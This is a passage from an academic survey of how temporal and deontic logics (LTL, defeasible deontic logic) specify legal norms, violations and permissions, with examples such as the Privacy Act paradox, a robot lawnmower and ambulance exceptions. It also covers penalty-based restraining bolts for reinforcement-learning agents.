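2. If not, does it ever collect personal information without an order? If it doesn't, the run is fully compliant. The other two formulas are false, because each would now need an unauthorised collection of personal information.
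3. If it does, does destruction follow every such collection? If so, the run is weakly compliant, and if not, it is violating. The formula for full compliance is false either way.

Every run gets exactly one answer, so exactly one of the three formulas is true of it. The disputed run gets its answer at the first question, because the company collects medical information at t1 without an order. The formula for violation is true of this run and the other two are false, which matches the lawyers' verdict.

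The formulas also give the right results for the runs that N1 to N4 wrongly reject. The company that destroys its illegally collected addresses and never collects medical information is weakly compliant. The company that leaves its order unused and the one that waits for its order are both fully compliant.

The reply also avoids a weakness in ⊗. Suppose a company without a court order collects addresses at t1, destroys them at t2, then collects more at t3 and keeps them. The formula ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true at t0 despite the second collection, because the definition requires only one collection with a destruction at the same time or later, and the events at t1 and t2 meet that requirement.

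Governatori's own test catches this company because he evaluates N1 from every state, and from t3 there is a collection but no destruction. But a model checker evaluates a formula from the first state, so an engineer would have to give it G(N1) instead of N1 to catch the second collection. The reply's violating formula catches it from t0, because its F is true if a collection without a later destruction occurs anywhere in the run.

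Alechina and colleagues admit in a footnote that the reply still treats destruction crudely. They keep *B* as a single fact to make comparison with the original easier, but suggest that ¬*read* U *destroyed* would express the defence better. This formula means that nobody reads the data before the company destroys it. They add that a real law would set a time limit, such as the next state.

Without a time limit, destruction is never definitely overdue, so that part of the specification is not a safety property. Replacing F*B* with X*B* would set a limit of one state, and a software monitor could then report a violation as soon as the limit passed.

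The later version of the reply in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* adds that weak compliance can count as a small violation that deserves a small sanction.

### The same paradox in standard deontic logic

Governatori himself says that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic as well as in LTL. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable state of affairs, and permitted if it is true in at least one.

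The trouble comes from what counts as acceptable. The law tolerates a company that collects addresses illegally and then destroys them, so one might count its situation as acceptable, though less than ideal. If so, there is an acceptable state in which a company collects personal information without a court order. By the definition, that collection is permitted, and under section 3 so is collecting medical information.

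Governatori conjectures that every logic has a version of the paradox if it defines permission as truth in at least one state that is legal in this loose sense. He leaves checking existing deontic logics to later work. If he is right, the paradox comes from this definition of permission rather than from the temporal operators, so it is a weaker objection to LTL in particular.

The conjecture also explains why the reply succeeds. Alechina and colleagues distinguish full from weak compliance, and no fully compliant run contains an unauthorised collection of personal information. If "permitted" meant "happens on some weakly compliant run", the paradox would return, even though the three formulas classify every run correctly.

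### The version for business software

In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi use the argument to criticize the software with which companies check their procedures. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks* (2015), which Governatori supervised, Hashmi works through the Privacy Act version in detail. That version concerns COMPAS, a framework in which users combine ready-made patterns that the software translates into LTL.

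Hashmi shows that two of the patterns that look suitable for section 1 produce a formula that is always false when combined. "isAbsent" means that something never happens, and "Else" introduces a compensation. Together they require the company never to collect personal information and also to collect some. He repairs the formula by substituting Governatori's ⊗.

COMPAS also has no pattern for permission. One might think that it doesn't need one, since nobody can violate a permission. Hashmi answers with a company that checks that it has a court order and then collects personal and medical information. This is legal, but the software would reject it if it had no way to lift the ban on collecting medical information. He therefore uses F*A* for the missing permission and arrives at two formulas:

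- G(*C* ∨ G¬*A* ∨ F(*A* ∧ F*B*))
- G(F*A* ∨ G¬*D*)

He tests them on a process in which the company collects personal information, then collects medical information, then destroys the personal information, all without a court order. Both formulas are true, so the software would approve an illegal process.

This time the two collections happen in different states, and F*A* stays true only because Hashmi labels each state with everything the company has done so far. Once the company has collected personal information, *A* stays true forever, even after it has destroyed the data. If *A* and *D* were true only during the collection itself, the second formula would be false at the second task, because the company collects medical information then and no personal information afterwards, and the software would correctly reject the process.

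Labels that accumulate in this way also miss repeated actions. If the company collected more addresses after destroying the first set, the labels would not change, because *A* and *B* would already be true. Such labels can also make the formulas of Alechina and colleagues give the wrong result. Suppose a company collects medical information legally and its court order then expires. If *D* stays true, the next state has *D* without *C*, which makes the violating formula true even though the company has done nothing wrong. Anyone who writes a temporal formula therefore has to decide whether *D* means "is collecting" or "has collected".

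With either kind of label, replacing Hashmi's second formula with G(*C* ∨ ¬*D*) corrects it for this process. Under the new formula, the company may collect medical information only when it has a court order, and the formula is false at the second task. The error is again the use of F*A* for "permitted", so the new framework and process reveal no new difficulty for LTL.

### What someone has to know to write the right formula

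Governatori's objection that people have to do the legal reasoning before they can write a correct formula fits the Privacy Act well. Section 3 refers to permission to collect personal information without mentioning court orders. Whoever writes the formulas has to read section 1 to learn that this permission requires a court order, and has to see that the defence in section 2 creates no permission. The lawyers drew the same conclusions when they judged the case. The three formulas record these conclusions, but one couldn't derive them from the formulas alone.

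How much work this takes depends on what people have to classify. Hashmi considers letting an expert mark by hand which obligations are in force at each state of a process. In a case study he reports, this would have involved more than 25,000 states and over 100 obligations for a medium-sized process of about 40 tasks, which is clearly too much. Alechina and colleagues instead wrote three short formulas that apply to any process, however many states it has.

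Changes in the law are a better test. Suppose Parliament amends section 1 so that companies may also collect personal information with the customer's consent. In a defeasible deontic logic, an engineer adds a rule that consent permits the collection and gives that rule priority over the ban. Section 3 needs no change, because the logic derives its permission from the one in section 1. In LTL, *C* occurs six times across the three formulas, and the engineer has to replace each occurrence with "court order or consent". Defining a fact called *authorised* would reduce this to a single edit, but somebody would still have to notice that sections 1 and 3 depend on the same authorisation.

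Governatori and four co-authors restated the objection five years after the reply, in *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues, 2021). They report the argument that LTL and similar logics can model norms properly, but that such models are useless for checking processes because they need an "external oracle" to identify the compliant runs. This is narrower than the claim that LTL fails to represent real norms. They recommend defeasible deontic logic instead, and apply it to a hospital in Turin that treats acutely ill patients at home.

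Their example comes from EU data protection law. One rule forbids the hospital from processing personal data, and a stronger rule permits it once the patient has consented. Other rules permit processing that is necessary for a contract or to protect someone's vital interests. If the law changes, the hospital edits the rules, and the software identifies the processes that no longer comply.

People still have to translate each article into a rule, decide which rule prevails, and mark which facts are true at each task. The exceptions in this example would also be easy to write in LTL, as G(*process* → (*consent* ∨ *contract* ∨ *vital*)), where *vital* means that somebody's vital interests are at stake. The defeasible logic has a clearer advantage in the Privacy Act, where one permission depends on another. Under that logic, a collection is permitted only if the permission can be derived from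 a rule, so a company that collects addresses without permission gains no permission to collect anything else.

The two approaches can also be combined. If someone writes the Privacy Act as defeasible rules, the algorithm of Neufeld and colleagues can check all sixteen combinations of the four facts. The six bad combinations are those with no court order and at least one kind of collection. Ruling them out gives a formula equivalent to the reply's formula for full compliance, and nobody has to work out by hand that section 3 depends on a court order.

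Neufeld and colleagues tried their method on a rule with the same structure, in a game where a merchant gathers wood in a forest. The merchant may pick up wood only if he has none, and if he may pick up wood, he may also cut down a tree. The resulting formula forbids him to do either while he is carrying wood. Permission to pick up wood becomes a condition about what he is carrying, just as permission to collect medical information becomes a condition about court orders.

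The algorithm considers only full compliance, so it treats a company that destroys illegally collected addresses the same as one that keeps them. To account for the defence in section 2, someone still has to write the formula for weak compliance by hand or change the rules before running the algorithm.

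## What does a specification say after a rule has been broken?

Suppose a robot lawnmower must keep off the flowerbed. If *a* means that the mower is on the flowerbed, the compliance specification is G¬*a*. The mower works from step 1 to step 10, and at step 3 it skids onto the flowers. It may drive off at once, drive off but come back for step 7, or stay there until step 10. The gardener would much prefer the first, but G¬*a* is false of all three runs.

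### The verdict is final

A formula can be false of the steps so far and still become true later. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, distinguish four verdicts that a monitor can give after each step:

- Permanent satisfaction: the formula is true so far, and every continuation keeps it true.
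- Current satisfaction: it is true so far, but some continuation would make it false.
- Current violation: it is false so far, but some continuation would make it true.
- Permanent violation: it is false so far, and every continuation leaves it false.

The mower currently satisfies G¬*a* after steps 1 and 2, and permanently violates it from step 3 onwards. The violation is permanent because G¬*a* expresses a safety property and the first three steps are a bad prefix. Some other formulas can be satisfied again after a violation. For example, GF *home*, which on a finite run means "home in the last state", alternates between current satisfaction and current violation as the car comes and goes.

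A violation is permanent if the automaton's current state is not accepting and the automaton can reach no accepting state from it. The automaton for G¬*a* has the same two states as the one for the red light, "clean" and "broken", and "broken" is a sink.

Winkler and colleagues also test a method called progression, which needs no automaton. After each step, it rewrites the formula into the condition that the rest of the run has to meet. While the mower stays on the lawn, G¬*a* doesn't change. At step 3 it becomes "false" and stays that way. So after the breach, no behaviour can meet the remaining specification, which no longer refers to the flowerbed.

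This is fine for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but it is a problem for an agent that has to keep working.

### Nothing left to lose

An agent can learn from an LTL formula by maximising the probability of satisfying it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) defines this objective by giving each run the value 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if not, so a policy's value is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. If the formula forbids stepping on the flowerbed, a run with one step on it and a run with eight both get 0.

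Suppose the lawn is wet, and the mower has a 10% chance of skidding into the flowerbed at step 3 whatever it does, so the best possible value is 0.9. A policy can reach 0.9 whether it leaves the flowerbed immediately after a skid or drives up and down it until step 10. If the only way out of the shed crosses the flowerbed, every policy has value 0 from the start, so all are optimal.

In practice, if the agent also earns a reward for finishing quickly, that reward breaks the tie. When the shortest route crosses the flowers, the agent will take it whenever it has already skidded. A shield that blocks risky actions doesn't help either, because after the skid every action leads to a violating run with probability 1, so the shield would block them all.

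Combining several rules in a single formula makes this worse. Suppose the mower must also stop when a child is near, and its specification is G¬*a* ∧ G(*child* → *stopped*). Once it has touched the flowerbed, the conjunction is false, and maximising the probability of satisfaction gives the mower no reason to stop for the child. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate formula for each rule. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), for example, looks for strategies that still guarantee some of an agent's goals when no strategy can guarantee all of them. But each formula is still either true or false, so after touching the flowerbed once, the mower has no reason to avoid the rest of the flowers.

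### Detecting a breach instead of forbidding it

The main approach is to negate the formula and attach a penalty to the negated formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) derives the violation specifications for the three kinds of obligation this way. Its compliance specifications also use the temporal operator R ("release"). The formula φ R ψ means that ψ stays true up to and including the first state where φ is true, or forever if φ never becomes true. It is equivalent to ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), so its negation is the "until" formula ¬φ U ¬ψ.

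| Obligation that *p*, triggered by *q*, with deadline *d* | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(*q* → *p*) | F(*q* ∧ ¬*p*) |
| Maintenance | G(*q* → (*d* R *p*)) | F(*q* ∧ (¬*d* U ¬*p*)) |
| Achievement | G(*q* → (*p* R ¬*d*)) | F(*q* ∧ (¬*p* U *d*)) |

The flowerbed rule is a punctual obligation with a trivial trigger, so its violation specification is F*a*.

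F*a* carries the same information as G¬*a*, but the agent's designer uses it differently. G¬*a* is a constraint that defines success, so a breach means total failure. The designer uses F*a* as a detector that triggers a deduction, say of 5 points, from whatever else the mower earns. After a skid, the mower loses 5 points but can still earn points by cutting the grass.

Rewarding the agent for satisfying the existing compliance specification, G(*q* → *p*), would also reward it for waiting in places where no rule applies, because the formula is true while *q* is false.

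### Anderson's reduction

Neufeld and colleagues took the idea of defining norms by their violations from Anderson, who in 1958 defined "*p* is obligatory" as

□(¬*p* → *s*),

where □ means "necessarily" and *s* is a fixed sentence about a sanction. Failing to do what one ought to do necessarily brings the sanction. He added the axiom ¬□*s*, which means that the sanction is avoidable. If *s* were necessary, □(¬*p* → *s*) would be true whatever *p* was, so everything would be obligatory, including both stopping and not stopping at a red light.

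The obligation stays in force while someone breaks it, as did the smoking ban, which used *viol* instead of *s*. Once a passenger smokes, *s* is true, and further rules can use *s* as a condition. They couldn't use the falsity of G¬*smoke* this way, because no label records it.

The meaning of *s* is less clear. If it means that somebody has applied the sanction, a thief whom nobody catches has broken no obligation, because her theft brought no sanction. Reading *s* as "she is liable to a sanction" avoids this problem. But Paul McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that liability may only mean that others are permitted to punish her, in which case the definition explains obligation in terms of permission. Reading *s* as "someone has violated a normative demand" seems circular too, since a demand is an obligation. They add that the definition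 is formally useful whether or not this problem is solved.

Anderson's definition is doubtful as an account of human law because many offences go unpunished. That problem hardly arises for a learning agent. The definition is true of the mower by construction, because the designer chooses the sanction and the software deducts it every time.

A single marker *s* doesn't identify which rule was broken, so the same marker would apply after the mower crushed a tulip as after it failed to stop for a child. The normative restraining bolt fixes this by giving each rule its own formula and penalty.

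A penalty also doesn't encode why the rule exists or how much it matters. A mower that gains 8 points by cutting across the flowerbed and loses 5 will still do so, because it comes out 3 points ahead. The penalty therefore has to exceed anything the agent could gain from the breach. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues chose their penalties by trial and error.

### Resetting the detector

When the mower skids at step 3, the detector, an automaton for F*a*, enters its accepting state and never leaves, because F*a* stays true whatever the mower does afterwards. Neufeld and colleagues deduct the penalty at every step that takes the automaton into an accepting state, including steps from that state back to itself. The mower would therefore be penalised at each step from 3 to 10, even if it was back on the lawn at step 4. The designer could instead apply the penalty only the first time, but then the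 mower would be penalised once however long it stayed off the lawn.

Their solution is to reset the automaton. When it reaches an accepting state, the agent incurs the penalty and the automaton returns to its initial state without taking another label as input. The table compares the methods on the mower's three runs.

| Method | On the flowerbed at step 3 only | At steps 3 and 7 | At steps 3 to 10 |
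|---|---|---|---|
| Value of G¬*a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties from F*a*, no reset | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Penalties from F*a*, first entry only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalties from F*a*, with reset | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Only the last method penalizes the mower less if it leaves the flowerbed and stays off it. Without a reset, the mower can reduce its total penalty only by finishing early.

Neufeld and colleagues describe this effect in their merchant game, where one rule forbids the merchant to enter areas where bandits attack. In their test, he has to pass through the first such area but can avoid the second if he settles for fewer resources. He avoids it with resets, but they note that without them he would have broken the rule again, since he would be punished either way after the first violation.

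Maintenance obligations need a different reset. Suppose a customer must keep a positive balance for thirty days after opening an account, and is overdrawn on days 5 and 6. The automaton has one state for before she opens the account, one for while the duty applies, and one for a violation. If it returned to its initial state after day 5, it would fail to detect the overdraft on day 6, because she doesn't open the account a second time. It therefore returns to the state it was in just before the violation.

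That reset would be wrong for an achievement obligation. If the automaton went back to "payment outstanding" when a customer missed the thirty-day deadline for an invoice, it would record a new violation at every step for as long as the label included "thirty days have passed". The automaton instead returns to its initial state and stays there until the next invoice.

Going back to the previous state causes errors at the start and end of a maintenance period. If the customer is already overdrawn when she opens the account, the previous state is the one from before the account existed, so the automaton misses every later day on which she stays overdrawn. If she is overdrawn on the day of the deadline, the automaton returns to the state in which the duty applies, although the duty has just ended, and it records another violation if she is still overdrawn the next day. A better rule would be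 to move to the state the automaton would have reached if she had complied.

The formula alone doesn't determine which reset to use. F(*q* ∧ (¬*d* U ¬*p*)) is the violation specification both for keeping *p* true until *d* and for achieving *d* before *p* fails. The same formula therefore applies to a cook who must keep the soup hot until the guests arrive and a host who must get the guests there before the soup goes cold. The cook's duty continues after the soup first cools, since she can reheat it, but the host's ends in failure. This is why the definition of a restraining bolt in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) lists maintenance obligations separately from the other two kinds.

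LTL formulas can also count breaches, up to a fixed number. F(*a* ∧ XF*a*) is true if the mower is on the flowerbed in at least two steps, and nesting another XF*a* inside changes this to at least three. Ten such formulas, each with one penalty that the agent incurs at the end, would produce the bottom row of the table for any ten-step run. Longer runs need more formulas, whereas the automaton with a reset works for runs of any length.

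### What the count measures

The 2025 paper builds the resets into the agent's decision process and uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm as a separate objective. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any of the norms, and prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. A maximally compliant policy may not exist if the norms conflict, because obeying one can then require breaking another.

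Discounting can lead a maximally compliant policy to break a rule more often. With a discount factor of 0.9, a breach now counts as 1, while breaches ten and eleven steps from now count as about 0.35 and 0.31. If the agent must choose between the one breach now and the two later, the policy chooses the two. Discounting may suit financial penalties, which are cheaper to pay later, but crushing a flower does the same harm at step 13 as at step 3. For runs of limited length, setting the discount factor to 1 gives a plain count of breaches.

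### Relaxing a task that no policy can complete

Engineers who weren't studying norms met a similar problem when they gave robots tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), planners that allow for this either relax the temporal constraint or replace it with a cost. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already looked for the policy closest to satisfying a formula when no policy could satisfy it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) let the agent depart from the formula and assigned a violation cost to each transition.

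*Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) lets the automaton make a transition that the current label doesn't allow, at a cost that depends on how far that label is from one that would allow it. Suppose the cost is 1 for each fact that differs. When the mower is on the flowerbed, the automaton for G¬*a* can stay in "clean" as if the mower were on the lawn, at a cost of 1. The three runs then have costs of 1, 2 and 8, the same as with resets, but this method starts from the compliance specification and needs no separate rule for returning from a sink.

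This method has a loophole, however, because the formula doesn't show whether a rule binds the driver or the traffic light. When a driver runs a red light, one can correct the label by adding *stopped* or by removing *red*, and either correction counts as one change.

The choice can change the total for maintenance obligations. If a customer opens an account while overdrawn and stays overdrawn for thirty days, treating her as if she had complied adds 1 to the total each day, while treating her as if she had never opened the account adds 1 altogether, because no duty then applies on the later days. A planner that minimises the total will choose the second option.

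*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted costs without changing the labels. It adds the constraints to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. An automaton monitors each rule during training and issues a cost when it detects a violation. The designer sets a weight for each rule and a budget for violations. The algorithm increases the penalty if the agent exceeds the budget and lets it fall if the agent stays under budget.

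In a test where a robot moved between coloured zones, two versions of the method hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 12% for a shielded agent. An agent with no LTL constraints had the lowest rate, 3.7%, but with three random seeds per method, the differences between the three lowest rates are well within the noise.

### Degrees of truth

Another approach is to keep the formula and give it more than two truth values. Tabuada and Neider did this in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015), which has five. For G¬*a* on an infinite run, they correspond to these cases, from best to worst:

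1. The mower is never on the flowerbed.
2. It is there at some steps, but only finitely many.
3. It is there infinitely often, and off it infinitely often.
4. It is off the flowerbed at some steps, but only finitely many.
5. It is always on the flowerbed.

This also gives conditionals a useful meaning. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) explains that "if always *p*, then always *q*" is fully true when *q* fails no more badly than *p* does. For example, a freezer might have to stay cold as long as the power stays on. If the power fails a few times, the freezer may warm up a few times, but it must not keep doing so forever.

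If the mower stays on the lawn forever after step 10, the five values can't distinguish its three runs, because all three fall into the second case. *Omega-Regular Robustness* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) refines the scale so that a run with two bad steps at the start ranks above one with a hundred. Its measure first considers whether the run satisfies the formula, then the part of the run that repeats forever, and finally the part before that. The ranking depends only on the set of runs that satisfy the formula, so nobody has to choose weights. For the same reason, it can't reflect that a child matters more than a flowerbed.

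### Choosing which rule to break

When an agent can't obey all its rules, minimum-violation planning looks for the behaviour that breaks them least, considering the most important rules first. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane. A car behind it can stay in the lane and make no progress, or leave the lane and drive round. Of the five paths they compare, the worst causes a collision. The path that makes the most progress never returns to the lane, so it ranks below one that makes slightly less progress but does return.

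Halder and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), which is similar to LTL but describes quantities such as distance and speed. STL has a built-in measure of how badly a run violates a formula. Minimum-violation planners that use LTL have to add a measure from outside the logic, which Halder and colleagues consider a severe limitation. But STL's standard measure for "always" uses only the value at the worst moment, so a car that crosses the line by 30 centimetres once gets the same score as one that does so eight times. This is the same problem as in the mower example. They therefore propose a new measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

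To apply the priorities, they round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In decimal form, a path with no collision, a lane violation of 2 and a delay of 7 would score 027, while one with no collision, a lane violation of 3 and a delay of 1 would score 031. The first path is preferred despite its longer delay, and an ordinary solver can find it by minimising the score.

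Strict priorities can go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car never leaves the garage, whatever its passenger wants. They suggest giving the more important rules larger weights, but not so large that a tiny improvement on one rule outweighs everything else. The car can then accept a small risk of collision to take its passenger somewhere.

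## Why can a temporal formula not grant a permission?

Penalties and priorities deal with rules that an agent breaks, but nobody can break a permission. An ambulance driver on an emergency call may drive through a red light. She complies with this permission whether she drives through or waits, so no run can be evidence against it. The permission still matters, because without it she would break the law by driving through.

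### Adding a formula removes runs

A specification is usually a list of formulas, and a run satisfies it if every formula on the list is true of the run. Adding a formula to the list may exclude more runs, or none if the list already implies it, but it can't bring back a run that an earlier formula excluded. If Runs(S) is the set of runs that satisfy every formula in S, then

Runs(S ∪ {φ}) = Runs(S) ∩ Runs({φ}) ⊆ Runs(S).

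A permission that makes an exception has to enlarge the set of compliant runs. G(*red* → *stopped*) excludes every run on which an ambulance passes a red light. Suppose an engineer adds the correct rule, G((*red* ∧ ¬*emergency*) → *stopped*), where *emergency* means that the vehicle is on an emergency call. The old formula implies the new one, so adding it leaves the set of compliant runs unchanged, and the ambulance still has to stop.

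Logicians call LTL monotonic because of this property. *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) says that MetateM, a programming language based on LTL, has no defaults because LTL is monotonic. Defaults work like defeasible rules.

The argument assumes that "and" joins the formulas. Joining them with "or" allows more runs, including some that should stay forbidden. For example, G(*red* → *stopped*) ∨ F(*emergency* ∧ *red* ∧ ¬*stopped*) is true of the ambulance's run, but also of a run on which the driver passes one red light on a call and another on her way home from work. To exclude the second run, the part after "or" would have to cover her behaviour at every red light. It would then be the complete corrected rule, and the old formula would be redundant.

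No run can break a permission taken on its own, so its compliance specification must be true of every run, like G(*red* ∨ ¬*red*). Such a specification is useless because the permission to whistle and the permission to sell fireworks both have the same one. We can specify a set of obligations by writing a formula for each and joining them with "and", but if the set includes an exception, the exception has no effect. The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* covers only regulative norms, which it defines as norms that agents can violate, and this definition excludes permissions.

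Other people can prevent someone from using a permission. A police officer who blocks the ambulance, for example, may be breaking a norm that protects the driver. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines a right as a permission for one party that creates an obligation for another. Its example is the US Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, instead of actual damages and profits. An LTL formula can specify that the infringer pays what the owner chose, but not that the owner was free to choose.

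### Weak permission

Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, so it doesn't need a formula of its own. A specification S weakly permits whistling if some run satisfies both S and F *whistle*. If the town council later adds G¬*whistle* to S, no such run exists, which is correct because the ban ended the permission.

The outcome of this check is a fact about S as a whole. No formula within S expresses it, so another rule in S can't use it as a condition.

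LTL also gives different results from defeasible logic when rules conflict. Governatori and colleagues consider a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither has priority. In their logic, the rules block each other when a vehicle arrives in an emergency. The driver then has no obligation either way, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

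The corresponding LTL formulas are G(*vehicle* → ¬*enter*) and G(*emergency* → *enter*). Together they imply G¬(*vehicle* ∧ *emergency*), so the driver violates the specification whether or not she enters.

### Strong permission

A strong permission is an explicit norm, but giving it a formula with the same form as an obligation makes the permitted act compulsory. Governatori and colleagues show this with a rule that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception is written as an obligation to make a U-turn where there is a sign, and it has priority over the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. Their logic can avoid this by treating the permission as a defeater, which only blocks the prohibition.

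Some strong permissions are not exceptions to any prohibition. In *Input/Output Logic With a Consistency Check*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2021) describe a restaurant whose lunch menu offers all three courses, a starter with a main course, or a main course with a dessert. These combinations are strongly permitted. Ordering only a starter and a dessert is weakly permitted at most, because no rule forbids it but the menu doesn't offer it. A compliance specification can't record this difference, because none of these orders breaks a prohibition.

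Strong permissions can also limit future legislation. Olszewski and colleagues call an act dynamically permitted if a ban on it would lead to a ban on something that the rules already permit. Suppose national law lets ambulances on call pass red lights, and a town wants to ban all vehicles from passing the red light on its bridge. The ban would cover ambulances, so it would conflict with the national permission.

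This conflict would not show up in LTL. The town's formula, G((*bridge* ∧ *red*) → *stopped*), is consistent with the national one, since an ambulance can satisfy both by stopping. No run of a vehicle on the bridge would show the conflict either, because it is between the two rules.

An engineer could protect the permission by checking, after every amendment, that some run still satisfies the specification together with F(*bridge* ∧ *red* ∧ *emergency* ∧ ¬*stopped*). The town's ban would fail this check. But the check can only detect that the permission is missing. If the specification never contained the exception, the check would fail from the start, and the engineer would have to rewrite the prohibition to add it.

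### Other possible futures

An LTL formula describes one run, but a permission seems to concern alternatives, which branching-time logics such as CTL\* can describe. In CTL\*, Eφ means that φ is true on some possible continuation of the run so far. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example EX *p* ∧ EX¬*p*, which means that *p* is true in some possible next state and false in another. One might therefore express the permission to whistle as EF *whistle*.

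However, this formula expresses an ability. A burglar outside an open window can steal the silver, so EF *steal* is true, but he has no permission to steal it.

A better version considers only compliant futures. If Φ is the compliance specification, E(Φ ∧ F *whistle*) means that some possible future contains whistling and no violation. This can be true even if nobody ever whistles, and it is false if Φ forbids whistling.

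But we have to know what counts as compliant before we can write this formula. If Φ is G(*red* → *stopped*), no compliant future contains an ambulance passing a red light, so the ambulance has no permission. If Φ already contains the exception, the formula can be true, but it adds nothing to Φ, so it expresses a weak permission and can't create a strong one. Φ also has to specify full compliance, because the Privacy Act paradox would return with weak compliance.

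The operator E ranges over what can physically happen, which causes further errors. An ambulance that has permanently broken down can't pass any red lights, so it would lose its permission to pass them. A passenger who is smoking on a plane has no future that satisfies G¬*smoke*, because every continuation includes the present state. She would therefore have no permission to do anything, even to put out her cigarette.

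The truth of a branching formula also depends on a whole set of runs. Suppose an ambulance and a private car both wait at a red light, and the labels record only *red* and *stopped*. Their runs are identical, although only the ambulance could lawfully have driven on. An automaton that takes the labels of a single run as input can't distinguish the two cases.

### Writing the exception into the rule

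Rewriting the prohibition does work. If *p* is always obligatory but a strong permission allows ¬*p* when *q* is true, Neufeld and colleagues replace both norms with the single obligation O(*p*|¬*q*), whose compliance specification is G(¬*q* → *p*). The argument about removing runs does not apply here because the new formula replaces a stronger one instead of being added to it.

Legal norms that include permissions can often be rewritten as a short formula that separates legal from illegal behaviour, although Governatori argues that a formalism without permissions can't represent most real legal norms. For example, section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. Governatori and colleagues represent this with a rule that forbids credit activities and a stronger rule that permits them for anyone with a licence.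 In LTL, G(*credit* → *licence*) is enough to specify compliance with both rules.

The section goes on to list exceptions for people who have no licence, and each of these adds an alternative after the arrow. Exceptions can have exceptions too. If ambulances on call must still stop when a pedestrian is crossing, the traffic rule becomes

G((*red* ∧ (¬*emergency* ∨ *pedestrian*)) → *stopped*).

Neufeld and colleagues consider such rewriting tedious but possible. The rewriting also assumes that somebody knows all the exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trains agents under a supervisor that weighs arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat the norm and another can reinstate it, as the pedestrian does here. Alcaraz warns that having to find these arguments by hand could severely limit the approach,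 and proposes an algorithm that extracts them automatically.

Some logicians have changed the logic to avoid rewriting the old formula. In *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification*, Baral and Zhao start from an agent whose goal is always to be in states where *p* is true, and who later learns that other states are acceptable under certain conditions. Their extension of LTL, N-LTL, allows such exceptions to be added but requires declaring in advance whether they will be "strong" or "weak". A second logic, from Baral and Zhao's (2008) *Non-Monotonic Temporal Logics That Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, removes this restriction and allows exceptions to exceptions. In both logics a new statement can cancel an old conclusion, so the argument about removing runs doesn't apply.

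### Deriving the formula automatically

Neufeld and colleagues' algorithm keeps plain LTL and automates the rewriting. Its theorem prover tests every combination of basic facts, and the resulting specification forbids the bad combinations.

For the ambulance, one would write a rule that a red light makes stopping obligatory, and a stronger rule that an emergency call permits driving on. With *red*, *stopped* and *emergency* there are eight combinations. The four without a red light involve no obligation, and the other four come out as follows:

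| Facts when the light is red | Obligation to stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *stopped*, *emergency* | No, the permission defeats it | Allowed |
| *stopped*, ¬*emergency* | Yes, and the driver meets it | Allowed |
| ¬*stopped*, *emergency* | No, the permission defeats it | Allowed |
| ¬*stopped*, ¬*emergency* | Yes, and the driver doesn't meet it | Forbidden |

If the formula includes the false facts as well as the true ones, it becomes G¬(*red* ∧ ¬*stopped* ∧ ¬*emergency*). This is equivalent to the rule with the exception in its condition, but writing it doesn't require working out where the exception belongs.

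The number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The merchant game in which Neufeld and colleagues test the algorithm has 29 facts, which gives 536,870,912 combinations. The prover's running time grows only linearly with the size of the rules, but the total time is still exponential in the number of facts. An engineer could avoid most of this work in the game by leaving out facts that no norm mentions, because they can't affect what is obligatory. This would help much less with a legal code that mentions hundreds of facts.

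Actions cause a different problem, because labels describe states. A state where *driving* is true breaks no rule by itself, but taking a drink in that state does. Conversely, if stopping is an action, the algorithm forbids every state with a red light, because no label records that the driver is about to stop.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore add a second algorithm, which describes each action by the facts that hold before it and the facts that hold after it. For every combination of facts and every action, the prover derives the obligations again, with the action as an additional fact. There are two cases in which the algorithm adds a formula:

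- If the first algorithm forbade the state, but the action would meet every obligation there, the second one allows the state and makes the action mandatory in it.
- If the state was allowed, but the action would break an obligation there, the algorithm prohibits the action in that state.

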